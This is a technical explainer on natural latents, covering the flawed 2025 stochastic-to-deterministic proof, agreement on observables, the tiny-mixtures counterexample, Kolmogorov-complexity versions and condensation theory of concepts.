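| Latent | Largest error as a deterministic latent (bits) |
|---|---|
| The hidden bit | 0.469 |
| A copy of one reading | 0.472 |
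| A constant | 0.528 |
| Whether both readings are 1 | 0.236 |

The hidden bit's largest stochastic error is 0.091 bits, and the first three candidates all have errors more than five times as large. The error for "both readings are 1" is only 2.6 times as large, although nothing in the setup suggests treating 1 differently from 0. The reader who found this candidate said that the factor easily exceeds five for other distributions, even with candidates like this one. None of these examples disproves the conjecture, since some untried latent may do better, but they suggest that the conversion can greatly increase the error.

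### The August 2025 proof and its flaw

On 22 August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* claimed to prove that if all three errors of a stochastic natural latent are at most ε, then a deterministic natural latent exists with errors of around 9ε.

The argument started by resampling the latent from X₂ alone. The new latent depends on X₁ only through X₂, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. A lemma from an earlier post then supposedly bounded the other errors by a fixed multiple of ε.

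The next step of the proof applied to latents that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can reduce one error without increasing another. Calculus was used to show that if two values of such a latent can occur with the same value of X₂, they give the same probabilities for one of the observables and can be merged without increasing any error. Once all such values are merged, each value of X₂ is compatible with only one value of the latent, so X₂ determines the latent.

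The flaw was in the lemma, whose proof replaced KL divergence with a squared distance. That approximation is good only when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. To meet that condition, the proof scaled most of the probabilities down until the differences between them were tiny. But scaling 0.2 and 0.1 down to 0.002 and 0.001 leaves their ratio at 2, so the approximation is no better than before. Numerical counterexamples then showed that resampling from one observable can increase the redundancy error by an arbitrarily large factor, so no constant-factor version of the lemma is true.

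Jeremy Gillen reported the error in a comment. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* later described Harwood and Gillen's attempts to prove the result another way. It includes a simple general bound. If X₁ and X₂ together determine a latent, its redundancy errors are at most H(X₂|X₁) and H(X₁|X₂). This bound is enough when the observables nearly determine each other, but not for two chunks of gas, which share a temperature and almost nothing else.

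The flaw leaves the September 2025 theorems intact, but it removed the argument that they cover every case where a stochastic natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell withdrew that claim in an update to the post that introduced the paper. This matters in practice because stochastic natural latents are easier to find in data: a researcher can look for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Finding such a triple no longer guaranteed that a deterministic natural latent of similar quality existed, so only the weaker Fundamental Theorem applied.

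*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* now links to a replacement proof dated 11 August 2026. If the new proof is correct, it closes the gap, though the result's usefulness depends on how much larger the deterministic errors can be. The first proof's history is a good reason to wait for independent checking before relying on the second.

Even a correct proof would give Alice a different latent from the one she started with. In an example from the discussion of the 2025 proof, her latent is the temperature of a room, and the observables are whether the mirror is foggy and whether she has goose pimples. Neither reveals the exact temperature. If the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that give her goose pimples, the deterministic natural latent is roughly whether the temperature is in that range. She can guarantee that this latent translates into Bob's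 model, but she can't guarantee it for the temperature itself.

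## What must the two agents share about the observables?

A foggy mirror and goose pimples can tell Alice roughly how warm a room is, but the theorems connect her latent to Bob's only if his model also contains those two variables. Wentworth and Lorell call the full requirement Agreement on Observables. If Mᴬ is Alice's model and Mᴮ is Bob's, then for all values x₁ and x₂,

P(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ | Mᴬ) = P(X₁ = x₁, X₂ = x₂ | Mᴮ)

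The agents must therefore share the variables, their joint distribution and their division into X₁ and X₂.

Agreeing about each observable separately isn't enough. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that two lamps are each on half the time. Alice thinks one switch controls both, so she expects the lamps always to match. Bob thinks each lamp has its own switch, so he expects them to match half the time. The position of the single switch is an exact natural latent for Alice. For Bob, the lamps are independent, so a constant is an exact mediator, but it leaves one bit of uncertainty about Alice's latent.

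### What the agents can disagree about

X doesn't have to include everything the agents could observe. For example, Alice and Bob can agree about two chunks of gas even if they disagree about tomorrow's weather.

The agents can also disagree about causes. Suppose Alice thinks air pressure drives both a barometer reading and the next day's storm, while Bob thinks the barometer causes the storm. The condition requires only that they make the same predictions about the reading and the storm, which they can do as long as nobody tampers with the barometer.

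Mediation only has to hold within each agent's own model, so neither model has to be right, and both can be wrong in the same way. But the translation then holds only for outcomes the agents consider possible. In the example where two people pick their numbers from {1, 2} or {3, 4}, suppose the numbers turn out to be 1 and 4. Alice's block label is "low" when computed from the first number and "high" when computed from the second. Both agents gave this outcome zero probability, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

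### One distribution, several natural latents

How the observables are divided into parts matters as much as their distribution. Suppose the two diaries from earlier contain only their entries about the rain and the election. Let p and q be what the first and second diaries say about the rain, and let r and s be the winners they name. The diaries always agree, so p = q and r = s. The rain and the election are independent, and each has two equally likely outcomes.

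| Division | X₁ | X₂ | Natural latent | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By diary | (p, r) | (q, s) | Rain and winner | 2 bits |
| By topic | (p, q) | (r, s) | A constant | 0 bits |
| One entry against the rest | p | (q, r, s) | Rain | 1 bit |

If we divide the entries by diary, each part reveals both facts, which determine all four entries. Dividing by topic puts both copies of each fact in the same part, so the parts are independent. In the last row, the parts share only the fact about rain. The joint distribution of the four bits is the same for every division.

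Treating the four entries as four separate observables gives no natural latent. The rain entries are independent of the election entries, so only a constant is a redund over all four, and a constant doesn't explain why p equals q.

Now suppose Alice divides by diary and Bob divides by topic. Each has an exact natural latent over their own parts, and they agree on every bet about the diaries. But Bob's latent is a constant, so knowing it leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. Bob's latent doesn't mediate between her two parts, so Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

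A reply in the discussion of *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives a more realistic case. The features cats share are a natural latent over all the world's cats, while one cat's genome is a natural latent over that cat's cells. Someone who divides the world into cats and someone who divides a cat into cells will find different latents, even if they agree about all the biology.

Some latents depend much less on the division. Suppose four distant chunks of gas are independent given the temperature, and the temperature can be determined from any one of them. Alice could use the first two chunks and Bob the last two. Temperature is a natural latent over each pair, so by uniqueness each agent's natural latent is equivalent to temperature, and therefore to the other agent's. They still have to agree on the joint distribution of all four chunks, but they don't have to use the same two.

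### How agents might settle on a division

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it. One commenter on the December 2023 post argued that agents have little choice about this, because their sensors and actuators occupy particular places. They can still choose how large to make each part.

The size of the chunks treated as observables matters a good deal. A reader of *Natural Latents The Concepts*, a post that introduces the idea informally, pointed out that you can't tell from a single atom whether it belongs to a dog, but you can from a larger chunk or a piece of DNA. For a precisely engineered nanomachine, perhaps no small chunk reveals what the whole machine is doing. One of the post's authors suggested in reply requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms reveal the dog. The simplest version of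 this requirement fails, because a code can hide a message so that any 2% of the variables reveals it and any smaller sample reveals nothing. Limiting how much information each variable can hold might solve the problem.

Agents could also try many divisions and keep the one with the largest natural latent. There are seven ways to split the four diary entries into two groups. Four of them separate one entry from the rest, and the latent is a single fact. The split by topic gives a constant latent. The other two put one copy of each fact on each side and give the same 2-bit latent. Alice and Bob would therefore find the same latent without discussing how to divide the entries.

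This doesn't always work, because the two agents may choose different splits. In the earlier example with three coin tosses, X₁ = (a, b), X₂ = (b, c) and X₃ = (c, a). Separating any one observable from the other two gives a natural latent of 2 bits, which is a copy of that observable. Alice's split might give (a, b) and Bob's (b, c), and each latent would leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the other. Searching every split also quickly becomes impractical, since a hundred variables can be divided into two groups in about 6 × 10²⁹ ways.

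Another danger is that a flexible enough search will find a pattern in anything. One reader wanted a method that finds the concept of a tree in a thousand examples of trees, but finds none common to car tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpapers and philosophy papers. Almost everything is at least slightly correlated, so finding some shared information doesn't show that there is a common concept.

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* considers how communication could help. In its example, a customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", the bartender points at a picture to check, and the customer gets the drink they expected. Both are Solomonoff inductors, idealised reasoners that predict by looking for short programs that reproduce their data. The post replaces the probabilistic conditions for a natural latent with conditions on the length of these programs.

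The customer and the bartender both try to sort the drinks into independent groups that each have a nontrivial natural latent. If such a sorting exists, it is unique, because drinks whose descriptions share information must go in the same group, and drinks not linked by a chain of such pairs must go in different groups. The two agents therefore find the same groups. Uniqueness within each group makes their latents equivalent, so pointing at one drink is enough to pick out its kind.

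The same rule would sort the four diary entries into a rain group and an election group, each with a natural latent of 1 bit. But the rule could put everything in one group if a chain of weak correlations connected all the drinks. The post's main answer is that both agents condition on background knowledge, which should remove most of these connections. Each agent can use only knowledge it expects the other to have, so the two must agree on more.

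The post also assumes that both agents already divide the world into the same individual drinks and observe all of them, which it calls "our most egregious simplification". It explains how they could sort the drinks into kinds, but not how they came to see a glass on a table as one thing. *Interoperable High Level Structures* describes the post's account as one of two separate models of how agents coordinate on concepts from a handful of examples. The other is Bayesian, and both deal mainly with nouns.

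### Choosing variables from a stream of data

Real agents receive a continuous stream of sensory data that doesn't arrive labeled as X₁ and X₂. A review of the December 2023 post says one of the theory's limitations is that it isn't clear how to identify these variables and separate them from the stream. The reviewer thought this was acceptable for now.

A reader of *Natural Latents The Concepts* made a stronger objection. If you need to know what dogs are before you can collect examples of dogs, then finding what the examples have in common doesn't explain where the concept came from. Choosing which properties to compare, such as fur or barking, raises the same problem, because picking those properties already requires knowing a lot about dogs.

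The reply compares this to a clustering algorithm, which uses each cluster's typical features to decide which objects belong to it, and uses those objects to work out the typical features. Each step depends on the other, but together they usually allow only a few solutions. This is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it leaves open which properties to compare. The reply calls that choice "a separate degree of freedom". The hope is that many different choices produce the same clusters.

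Wentworth and Lorell say in the September 2025 paper that the agents only need to be able to agree, or converge, on some way to break up X. This is enough for the theorem, which holds for any division they choose. But the diaries show that the division can determine whether a concept exists, so much of concept formation may happen before the theorem applies.

### Agents with different sensors

*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* gives both agents the same spreadsheet. A reader objected that this hardly ever happens. More realistically, each agent would have a private spreadsheet as well as a shared one. Alice may then want to tell Bob something from her private spreadsheet that his model has no latent for. The reply conceded that the paper's model is a toy in this respect.

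Another reader suggested relying on Aumann's agreement theorem, under which agents who start with the same beliefs can't knowingly continue to disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. The objector answered that Alice and Bob might lack the language to tell each other what they think, because their different data gave them different latents.

The theorems require the two agents to make the same predictions about the observables, but the agents can learn from different data. Alice may have learned about gases from thermometers and Bob from pressure gauges, and they can still assign the same distribution to the molecules in two chunks of gas. Neither has to measure the molecules, as long as both agents' models include them.

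The division of the observables into X₁ and X₂ can even come from the agents' different sensors. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a camera pointed at the same table from a different angle. X₁ could be the image from her camera and X₂ the image from his. Anything that both images reveal, such as the colour of the tablecloth, is then a redund. But each agent must model both cameras, and they must agree on how the images are related. An agent that predicts only its own camera's image has no distribution over the other image, so the theorems don't apply.

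When a group of agents has partly overlapping observations, Daniel C suggests, in the discussion of the September 2025 post, recording every set of observables that is enough to determine each latent. This would show which latents all the agents can work out. However, the proof of Theorem 1 needs two such sets with no observable in common. For example, suppose X₁, X₂ and X₃ are independent coin tosses. X₁ and X₂ together determine a copy of X₂, and so do X₂ and X₃. But a constant is an exact mediator over all three tosses, and it doesn't determine X₂.

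### Facts that the shared observables don't reveal

Neither diary mentions how the first diarist voted in the election. Suppose the two possible votes are equally likely whatever the diaries say. If Alice's latent includes the vote, reading both diaries leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the vote. Bob could use a copy of either diary as his latent, so Alice can't guarantee a translation that leaves less than 1 bit of uncertainty.

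As with the die roll Alice added to her latent earlier, more accurate agreement about X doesn't reduce this uncertainty. Daniel C considers the uncertainty a remaining challenge for translation between humans and AI, because people often care about things that typical sensors don't come close to determining.

Alice can sometimes solve the problem by choosing different observables. If X₁ is the diarist's ballot paper and X₂ is the diarist's honest remark to a friend about the vote, each reveals the vote. The vote is then a redund, so any mediator that Bob uses for these observables determines it. This works only if the fact leaves at least two separate traces and the agents agree in their predictions about both observables.

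### What happens as the agents learn more

Daniel C pointed out that Agreement on Observables only requires Alice and Bob to have the same beliefs about X before they learn about it. They can disagree afterward because an exact translation survives updating, as in the earlier case of an AI that observes X for a human.

The two agents don't have to learn the same things. In the example with the two number-pickers, suppose Bob's latent is a copy of X₁, so the values 1 and 2 mean "low" and the values 3 and 4 mean "high". If Alice then learns that X₂ is 3 and Bob learns nothing, she becomes certain that the block is "high", while he still gives "low" a probability of one half. They no longer agree about X, but the rule for translating his latent into hers hasn't changed.

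The relation can hold even if Alice's latent stops being natural. Suppose both agents learn that the two numbers have an even sum. The numbers must then be equal, and their shared value can be 1, 2, 3 or 4. The block label no longer mediates between the numbers, because it leaves 1 bit of dependence. The new natural latent is the exact number, which has 2 bits of entropy. But Bob's latent still determines the block label, so the old translation still works.

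With approximate latents, learning something that had probability q can multiply the chance of a wrong translation by up to 1/q. For example, an error rate of 0.1% could rise to 10% after the agents learn something that had a 1% chance.

Wentworth cautioned that updating can also magnify small disagreements between the agents' predictions. Suppose Alice and Bob disagree only about a set of outcomes to which both give a total probability of 0.1%. If they learn that one of those outcomes has happened, they may disagree about everything that remains. Wentworth suggested the version of natural latents based on short programs as a partial solution. A reader replied that this version seems to assume that both agents observe exactly the same data.

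Some discoveries also change an agent's model in ways that updating on X doesn't cover. Daniel C gives the example of learning that water is H₂O. We would like to say that "water" is the same concept before and after, but someone who knows the chemistry makes different predictions from someone who doesn't. Daniel C expects a complete theory will need a weaker notion of when two concepts are equivalent.

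## What if the two agents only nearly agree in their predictions?

The theorems assume that Alice's and Bob's predictions have already converged to exactly the same probabilities, but two agents who learned from different data will hardly ever agree exactly on everything. The error bounds allow Bob's latent to be an imperfect mediator and Alice's to be an imperfect redund, but they contain no term for a difference between the two agents' distributions over X₁ and X₂. When Wentworth and Lorell call their theorems robust to approximation error, they mean error in the natural latent conditions.

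In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell showed that even a slight disagreement about the observables can ruin the translation completely, at least if KL divergence is the measure of disagreement.

### The tiny mixtures counterexample

The example in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* is a communication channel. The input X₁ is a random string of a million bits. The output X₂, also a million bits, is a copy of X₁ if the channel works and an independent random string if it's broken.

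Alice is almost sure that the channel works, and Bob is almost sure that it's broken. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, which is about one in a quadrillion. If P₀ is the distribution for a working channel and Q₀ the distribution for a broken one, Alice's distribution P and Bob's distribution Q are

P = (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) P₀ + 2⁻⁵⁰ Q₀

Q = 2⁻⁵⁰ P₀ + (1 − 2⁻⁵⁰) Q₀

The agents' natural latents are completely different, even though the KL divergence between P and Q seems small for observables that hold two million bits. The divergence is about 50 bits in either direction, because it takes about 50 bits of evidence to turn one agent's beliefs into the other's.

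| Bits | Alice: the input string | Bob: a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation error | 0 | about 2⁻³⁰ |
| Redundancy error, X₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Redundancy error, X₂ | about 2⁻³⁰ | 0 |
| Entropy of the latent | 1,000,000 | 0 |

Each latent is natural in its own agent's model to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet Bob's latent gives no information about Alice's, so it leaves a million bits of uncertainty.

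The difference between the latents can be exponentially larger than the divergence between the distributions. With strings of N bits and a probability of 2⁻ᴹ for the other agent's hypothesis, the errors are about N/2ᴹ bits and the divergence is about M bits. If M stays at 50 and the strings grow to a trillion bits, the errors are still below a thousandth of a bit.

Mixtures like these also make it difficult to convert stochastic natural latents into deterministic ones. According to *Approximate natural latents have exact prices*, the remaining hard case of that problem is near these mixtures, and the post's Gaussian methods don't cover it.

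### Where the proof breaks

A simpler version, given here only as an illustration, makes the failure easier to see. Alice is certain that X₁ and X₂ are the same random string of k bits. Bob gives her distribution P a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰ and otherwise expects two independent strings. For every pair of matching strings, Bob's probability is at least 2⁻⁵⁰ times Alice's, so

D(P‖Q) = average under P of log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)] ≤ log₂ 2⁵⁰ = 50 bits

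This holds for any k. (The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because Alice rules out outcomes that Bob expects. The original example avoids this by giving Alice some doubt as well.) Alice's natural latent is the string, which has k bits of entropy. A constant is nearly natural for Bob, with a mediation error of about k × 2⁻⁵⁰ bits.

The bound in Theorem 1 adds Bob's mediation error to Alice's redundancy errors, which is valid only if all the errors are averages under the same distribution. Bob's mediation error is tiny because he thinks the strings match only about once in 2⁵⁰ cases. Alice thinks they always match, so under her distribution the same constant has a mediation error of k bits.

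Moving from Bob's distribution to Alice's therefore multiplies the error by about 2⁵⁰. With million-bit strings, an error of a billionth of a bit under Bob's distribution becomes an error of a million bits under Alice's.

Alice could avoid the mistake by calculating Bob's mediation error under her own distribution, but she would need to know how his latent depends on the observables.

### What counts as a small disagreement?

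A divergence of 50 bits is small only relative to the length of the strings. Alice and Bob disagree almost completely about whether the strings will match, and the total variation distance between P and Q is almost exactly 1. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two agents give to any one event, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

Now suppose that Bob instead expects the strings to match 99% of the time and to be independent the other 1%. Call this distribution R. The total variation distance between P and R is only 0.01. Alice's latent is a copy of X₁, and Bob's is a copy of X₂, which is an exact mediator. With strings of 100,000 bits, the uncertainty about her latent given his, under Bob's distribution, is

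H(X₁|X₂) ≈ 0.08 + 0.01 × 100,000 ≈ 1,000 bits

The first term is the uncertainty about whether the strings match, and the second comes from the 1% of cases in which Bob's string doesn't help predict Alice's. But anyone who guesses that Alice's string is the same as Bob's will be right 99% of the time.

| Strings of 100,000 bits | Bob expects independent strings (Q) | Bob expects 99% copies (R) |
|---|---|---|
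| KL divergence of P from Bob's distribution | 50 bits | 0.0145 bits |
| Total variation distance | almost 1 | 0.01 |
| Uncertainty about Alice's latent, given Bob's | 100,000 bits | about 1,000 bits |
| Chance that the translation is right | almost 0 | 99% |

Here, an error as large as 1,000 bits means only an occasional failure on a very long string. The chance of error is a better measure of how often Alice can rely on the translation.

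If errors are measured as probabilities, Theorem 1 still holds approximately when the agents nearly agree, at least when Bob's latent is an exact mediator. Suppose Alice has two ways of computing a redund, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂), and expects the results to differ with probability p. If the total variation distance between the agents' distributions is δ, Bob must expect the results to match with probability at least 1 − p − δ.

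In Bob's model, the two results are independent given the value of his latent. Let aᵥ and bᵥ be the probabilities, given that value, that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) equal v. The chance of a match is then the sum of aᵥ × bᵥ over all v, which can't exceed the largest bᵥ. So in Bob's model, the best guess at f₂(X₂) from his latent is right at least as often as the two results match, which is at least 1 − p − δ of the time. This guarantees 99% accuracy for R but almost none for Q.

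A sufficiently small KL divergence also gives a guarantee of this kind. Pinsker's inequality implies that if the divergence is D bits, δ is at most about √(0.35 × D). This bound is informative only when D is less than about 2.9 bits, so a divergence of 50 bits is far too large.

Wentworth and Lorell considered replacing KL divergence but were reluctant to give it up. They hope to connect natural latents to thermodynamics, and KL divergence fits the mathematics of both.

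### Should fifty bits be able to change a concept?

Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that its result was a problem. One imagined an experiment that settles which of two competing theories of the brain's neural activity is right. The experiment's outcome takes few bits to state, but it could change how researchers divide the brain into parts.

The same reader argued that the size of an update need not depend on the size of the system. Researchers could learn the result from the raw data, the whole paper, or only the abstract and the authors' names. These contain very different numbers of bits but could lead to the same change of mind. Another reader compared the result to a phase change, where a small change in conditions requires a very different description, but hoped that such points would be rare.

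These replies are convincing for a single agent that learns something new, but Alice still can't count on finding her concept in Bob's model.

A more promising reply is that realistic agents don't differ the way P and Q do. One reader thought that agents trained on slightly different data would be close by some other measure, possibly one that accounts for the effects of an agent's actions on the world. This is plausible, but nobody in the discussion produced a measure by which real agents are close and any two close agents must have matching latents.

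Agents may also avoid averaging incompatible hypotheses together. On this view, Alice and Bob would each keep one set of concepts for a working channel and another for a broken one. They agree exactly about what to expect in each case, so the theorems apply within each hypothesis. They disagree only about which set of concepts to use. However, both agents need to have separated the same hypotheses, and there are many ways to write one distribution as a mixture of others.

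*Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* calls tiny mixtures the "main remaining loophole" in its argument, but points out that the two agents make different predictions and could in principle run an experiment to test them. In the channel example, if the channel either always works or never does, the agents need to compare only the first 100 bits of one input and output. A match would move Bob from odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 against a working channel to odds of 2⁵⁰ to 1 in favour. Such a test is much harder to arrange when the agents disagree about rare events.

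### Choosing a different natural latent

The June 2024 post also suggests that the agents could choose latents less sensitive to the disagreement. Each agent uses its own conditional probabilities to draw a new value for X₁ given X₂ and a new value for X₂ given X₁, and takes the pair of new values as its latent. In the channel example, Alice's pair is nearly always two copies of the input, while Bob's is nearly always two unrelated random strings.

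The agents still disagree about what value the latent will have, but they roughly agree about what each value would mean. For example, if the pair consists of two identical strings, both agents would conclude that the input and output were that string. Wentworth and Lorell estimate that the distributions over X implied by the two agents' latents differ by about 100 bits on average, although the latents differ by a million bits in how much they reveal.

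An addition to the post in July 2024 proves a general bound. For n observables, the average divergence between the agents' resampled latents, given the same X, is at most

n × D(P‖Q)

Each of the n draws contributes the average divergence between the agents' conditional distributions for one observable given the rest. By the chain rule, this average is at most the divergence between their full distributions. For two observables and a divergence of 50 bits, the bound is 2 × 50 = 100 bits. Wentworth and Lorell call the bound "mediocre" because of the factor of n, and they expect a better proof could reduce it.

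Even without that factor, the bound is much too weak to give a translation. When the input and output match, Alice's pair is almost certain to be two copies of the input, but Bob's has only about a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of being the same. That is far more likely than guessing a million bits at random, but in practice Bob's latent will still never match Alice's.

They also considered a theory with only one distribution, the true distribution of the environment. Each agent would look for latents that, as far as it could tell, are natural over that distribution. This removes the disagreement from the theorem, but Alice would still need to know how close each agent's estimate was to the truth.

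### Latents that survive a change of odds

Some latents translate perfectly even when the agents' predictions differ greatly. In the example where two people pick numbers from {1, 2} or {3, 4}, suppose Alice thinks the low and high blocks are equally likely, while Bob thinks the low block has a 90% chance. The divergence of Alice's distribution from Bob's is 0.737 bits. The block label is still an exact natural latent in both models, and any exact mediator that either agent uses determines it. The agents agree on how the numbers depend on the block and disagree only about how likely each block is.

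*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (August 2024) gives a theorem about mixing several distributions P₁, …, Pₖ over the same observables, with weights α₁, …, αₖ that add up to 1. The same rule P(Λ|X) defines the latent throughout. If the latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and remains so as the weights change, then it is approximately natural over each of the original distributions.

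The post gives two versions of the condition. In the first, the errors must be at most ε for every choice of weights. The proof is then immediate, because one choice puts all the weight on P₁, another puts it all on P₂, and so on. The post calls this version trivial, but it is a useful test, and neither latent in the channel example passes it. If the working and broken channels have equal weight, Alice's latent has a redundancy error of about 500,000 bits, and Bob's constant has a mediation error of about the same size.

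The second version has much weaker assumptions. The errors must be at most ε for one choice of weights, and their gradient must be zero there, so a small change in the weights has no first-order effect on the errors. The claimed upper bound on the errors under Pⱼ is ε/αⱼ.

This holds for redundancy even without the gradient condition. The redundancy error of a mixture is at least the weighted average of its parts' errors, so no part's error can exceed ε/αⱼ.

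For mediation, the second version is false. Let X₁ be a fair bit. Under P₁, X₂ always equals X₁, and under P₂ it is always the opposite. If the two distributions have equal weight, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so a constant is an exact mediator. When P₁ has weight α, the constant's mediation error is 1 − h(α), where h is the entropy of a coin with bias α. This has a gradient of zero at α = ½, so the condition holds with ε = 0. But the constant has a mediation error of 1 bit under both P₁ and P₂. The error in the proof is in the step just after Jensen's inequality, where a weighted sum of averages under all the Pⱼ replaces an average under a single one.

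For variables with finitely many values, a stricter condition restores the result. The mediation error must be constant over a whole range of weights. Since the error is an analytic function of the weights, it is then constant for all weights, and the first version of the theorem applies.

The theorem came from asking what makes the redness of a marker the same thing as the redness of a car. One reader suggested an answer using pictures of red cars and red apples. If 99% of the pictures show cars, a latent that fits them is likely to be mostly about cars. But a latent that has to work for any proportion of cars and apples can keep only what they have in common, which is their redness.

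In the comments on *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural*, another reader described a trading firm that averages several models of share prices. If some "market factors" are a natural latent over two halves of the stock market however the firm weights its models, then every model must take those factors into account. The condition would fail if one model drew each price at random, because in that model one half of the market gives no information about the other. Wentworth endorsed this interpretation.

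For Alice and Bob, the mixture would consist of their own distributions. A latent that passes the first test is natural in both models, so it gives them a common concept despite their disagreement. But Alice can't run the test without knowing what Bob predicts. She could instead test her latent against a range of predictions he might plausibly make.

### Replacing probabilities with programs

Wentworth has said that the best current way to handle tiny mixtures is a version of the theory based on short programs. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* presents this version through a customer and a bartender who have to agree on kinds of drink. The observables are particular strings of data, x₁, …, xₙ, which both agents have seen, rather than random variables. Kolmogorov complexity, K, replaces entropy.

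An agent describes each string xᵢ in two parts. A string Λ contains information for use with all the data, and a string φᵢ contains the details of xᵢ. A fixed computer produces xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ. The two conditions become:

- **Mediation:** Λ and all the φᵢ together are within ε bits of the shortest such description of the entire data.
- **Redundancy:** for every i, Λ′ and φ′ᵢ together are within ε′ bits of the shortest such description of xᵢ alone.

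As in the probabilistic theory, each condition is easy to meet alone. Λ can contain all the data, with φᵢ saying only which string to print. Λ′ can be empty, with each φ′ᵢ describing its string from scratch. The theorem is that if Λ meets the first condition and Λ′ meets the second, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x is all the data. A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ. The logarithm covers overheads such as recording the lengths of strings. For a million bits of data it is about 20 bits, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. If both latents meet both conditions, a short program can compute either from the other.

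In the channel example, suppose both agents have seen the input and output, and the two strings match. The shortest description contains the string once, with an instruction to print it twice. Bob thought the channel was very unlikely to work, so that instruction might take 50 more bits in his way of describing the world than in Alice's. But it still saves him a million bits, so both agents have the string as their latent. If the strings are unrelated, both agents have an essentially empty latent.

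The disagreement now adds about 50 bits to the error, whereas in the probabilistic version it multiplied the error by 2⁵⁰. Wentworth claims that, in general, the divergence in bits between the agents' prior beliefs is added to the error terms. If the agents use different computers to define their shortest programs, the added error is the number of bits that one computer needs to simulate the other.

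Both agents must still have seen exactly the same strings x₁, …, xₙ, which is a serious limitation. Suppose Alice's latent is a random million-bit string and Bob has a copy with 1% of the bits flipped at random. A program that recovers her string from his needs about 81,000 bits to specify the errors.

In the probabilistic version, Alice and Bob can agree on a translation before either has seen the observables, and it will work for nearly any outcome they expect. The algorithmic theorem instead applies to data they already have. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so real agents would have to use the shortest descriptions they could find. The theorem guarantees a match only if those descriptions are close to the shortest possible.

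## Does the uniqueness extend to a whole system of concepts?

A natural latent is a single variable that must explain everything its observables share. Most models contain many hidden variables, most of which concern only part of what the agent observes. The earlier example with three coin tosses, where X₁ = (a, b), X₂ = (b, c) and X₃ = (c, a), has no natural latent under strong redundancy, even though each pair of observables has one toss in common.

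Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers cases like this. He attaches each latent to the set of observables it helps explain, and scores the whole collection on every question someone might ask about the data. He proves that two collections with good enough scores must roughly correspond.

### Notebooks and tags

In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Each visitor arrives with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk keeps the answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it bears on, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The goal is to minimize how much text the clerk fetches, regardless of how much shelf space the notebooks take up.

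Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both rely on differential equations. If each subject's notebook has its own chapter on them, the clerk must fetch that material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects. Putting it in a separate notebook tagged with both subjects avoids this. If that notebook were also tagged with a third subject that doesn't use differential equations, the clerk would fetch it needlessly whenever someone asked about that subject alone.

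In the probabilistic version, the questions are observables X₁, …, Xₙ and the notebooks are latents. A latent's scope is the set of observables it contributes to, and Λ(S) denotes the latent with scope S. Every possible scope has one latent, though most of these latents are usually constants. The latents whose scopes include Xᵢ must together determine Xᵢ.

A query Q is any set of observables. Its conditioned score is

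χ(Q) = Σ H( Λ(S) | every Λ(T) whose scope T strictly contains S )

where the sum runs over all scopes S that overlap Q. If S overlaps Q, so does any wider scope that contains S. Anyone who fetches Λ(S) therefore also has the latents with those wider scopes and can use them to decode it. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which adds up the full entropy of each latent without this conditioning.

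The latents in the sum determine the observables in Q, so χ(Q) is at least H(X_Q), the joint entropy of those observables. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every query. It is approximate to within ε if the difference, called the score gap, is at most ε bits for every query.

Demski finds the fetching rule somewhat artificial. The results depend on visitors asking several questions at once and on the clerk fetching every notebook with a matching tag. He thinks both assumptions are hard to justify except by the results they give. If the clerk could choose what to fetch, compressing each answer separately would be most efficient, and no shared notebooks would be needed. The score also doesn't include the work of computing an answer from the notebooks.

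### Three words on one topic

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example in which a fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Each of three words is then chosen independently at random from the topic's two options (cat and dog, or hammer and saw). One word has an entropy of 2 bits, two words together have 3, and all three have 4.

Kirchner compares three ways of storing this information. The first stores each word separately. The second gives the topic a scope of all three words and stores one more bit per word. The third limits the topic's scope to words 2 and 3, so it has to store word 1 in full.

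| Query | Entropy | Words stored separately | Topic filed under all three | Topic filed under words 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Words 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Words 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three words | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Only the second scheme is perfect. The other two lose a bit each time a query retrieves another copy of the topic.

The second scheme would also be perfect if each narrow latent were the whole word instead of a single bit. Given the topic, the word "dog" has only 1 bit of entropy, so the conditioned score for one word is still 1 + 1 = 2 bits. The simple score would be 1 + 2 = 3 bits, because it counts the topic twice.

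### When a perfect condensation exists

*Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, a 2026 reply to a later post by Eisenstat, splits the score gap into two parts:

χ(Q) − H(X_Q) = D(P ‖ P*) + H(latents in the sum | X_Q)

P is the joint distribution of the latents in the sum, and P* is the product in which each latent depends only on latents with strictly wider scopes. The first part measures the dependence between latents that the wider ones don't explain. The second measures the information in the latents that the observables in Q don't reveal. Neither can be negative, so a perfect score requires both to be zero.

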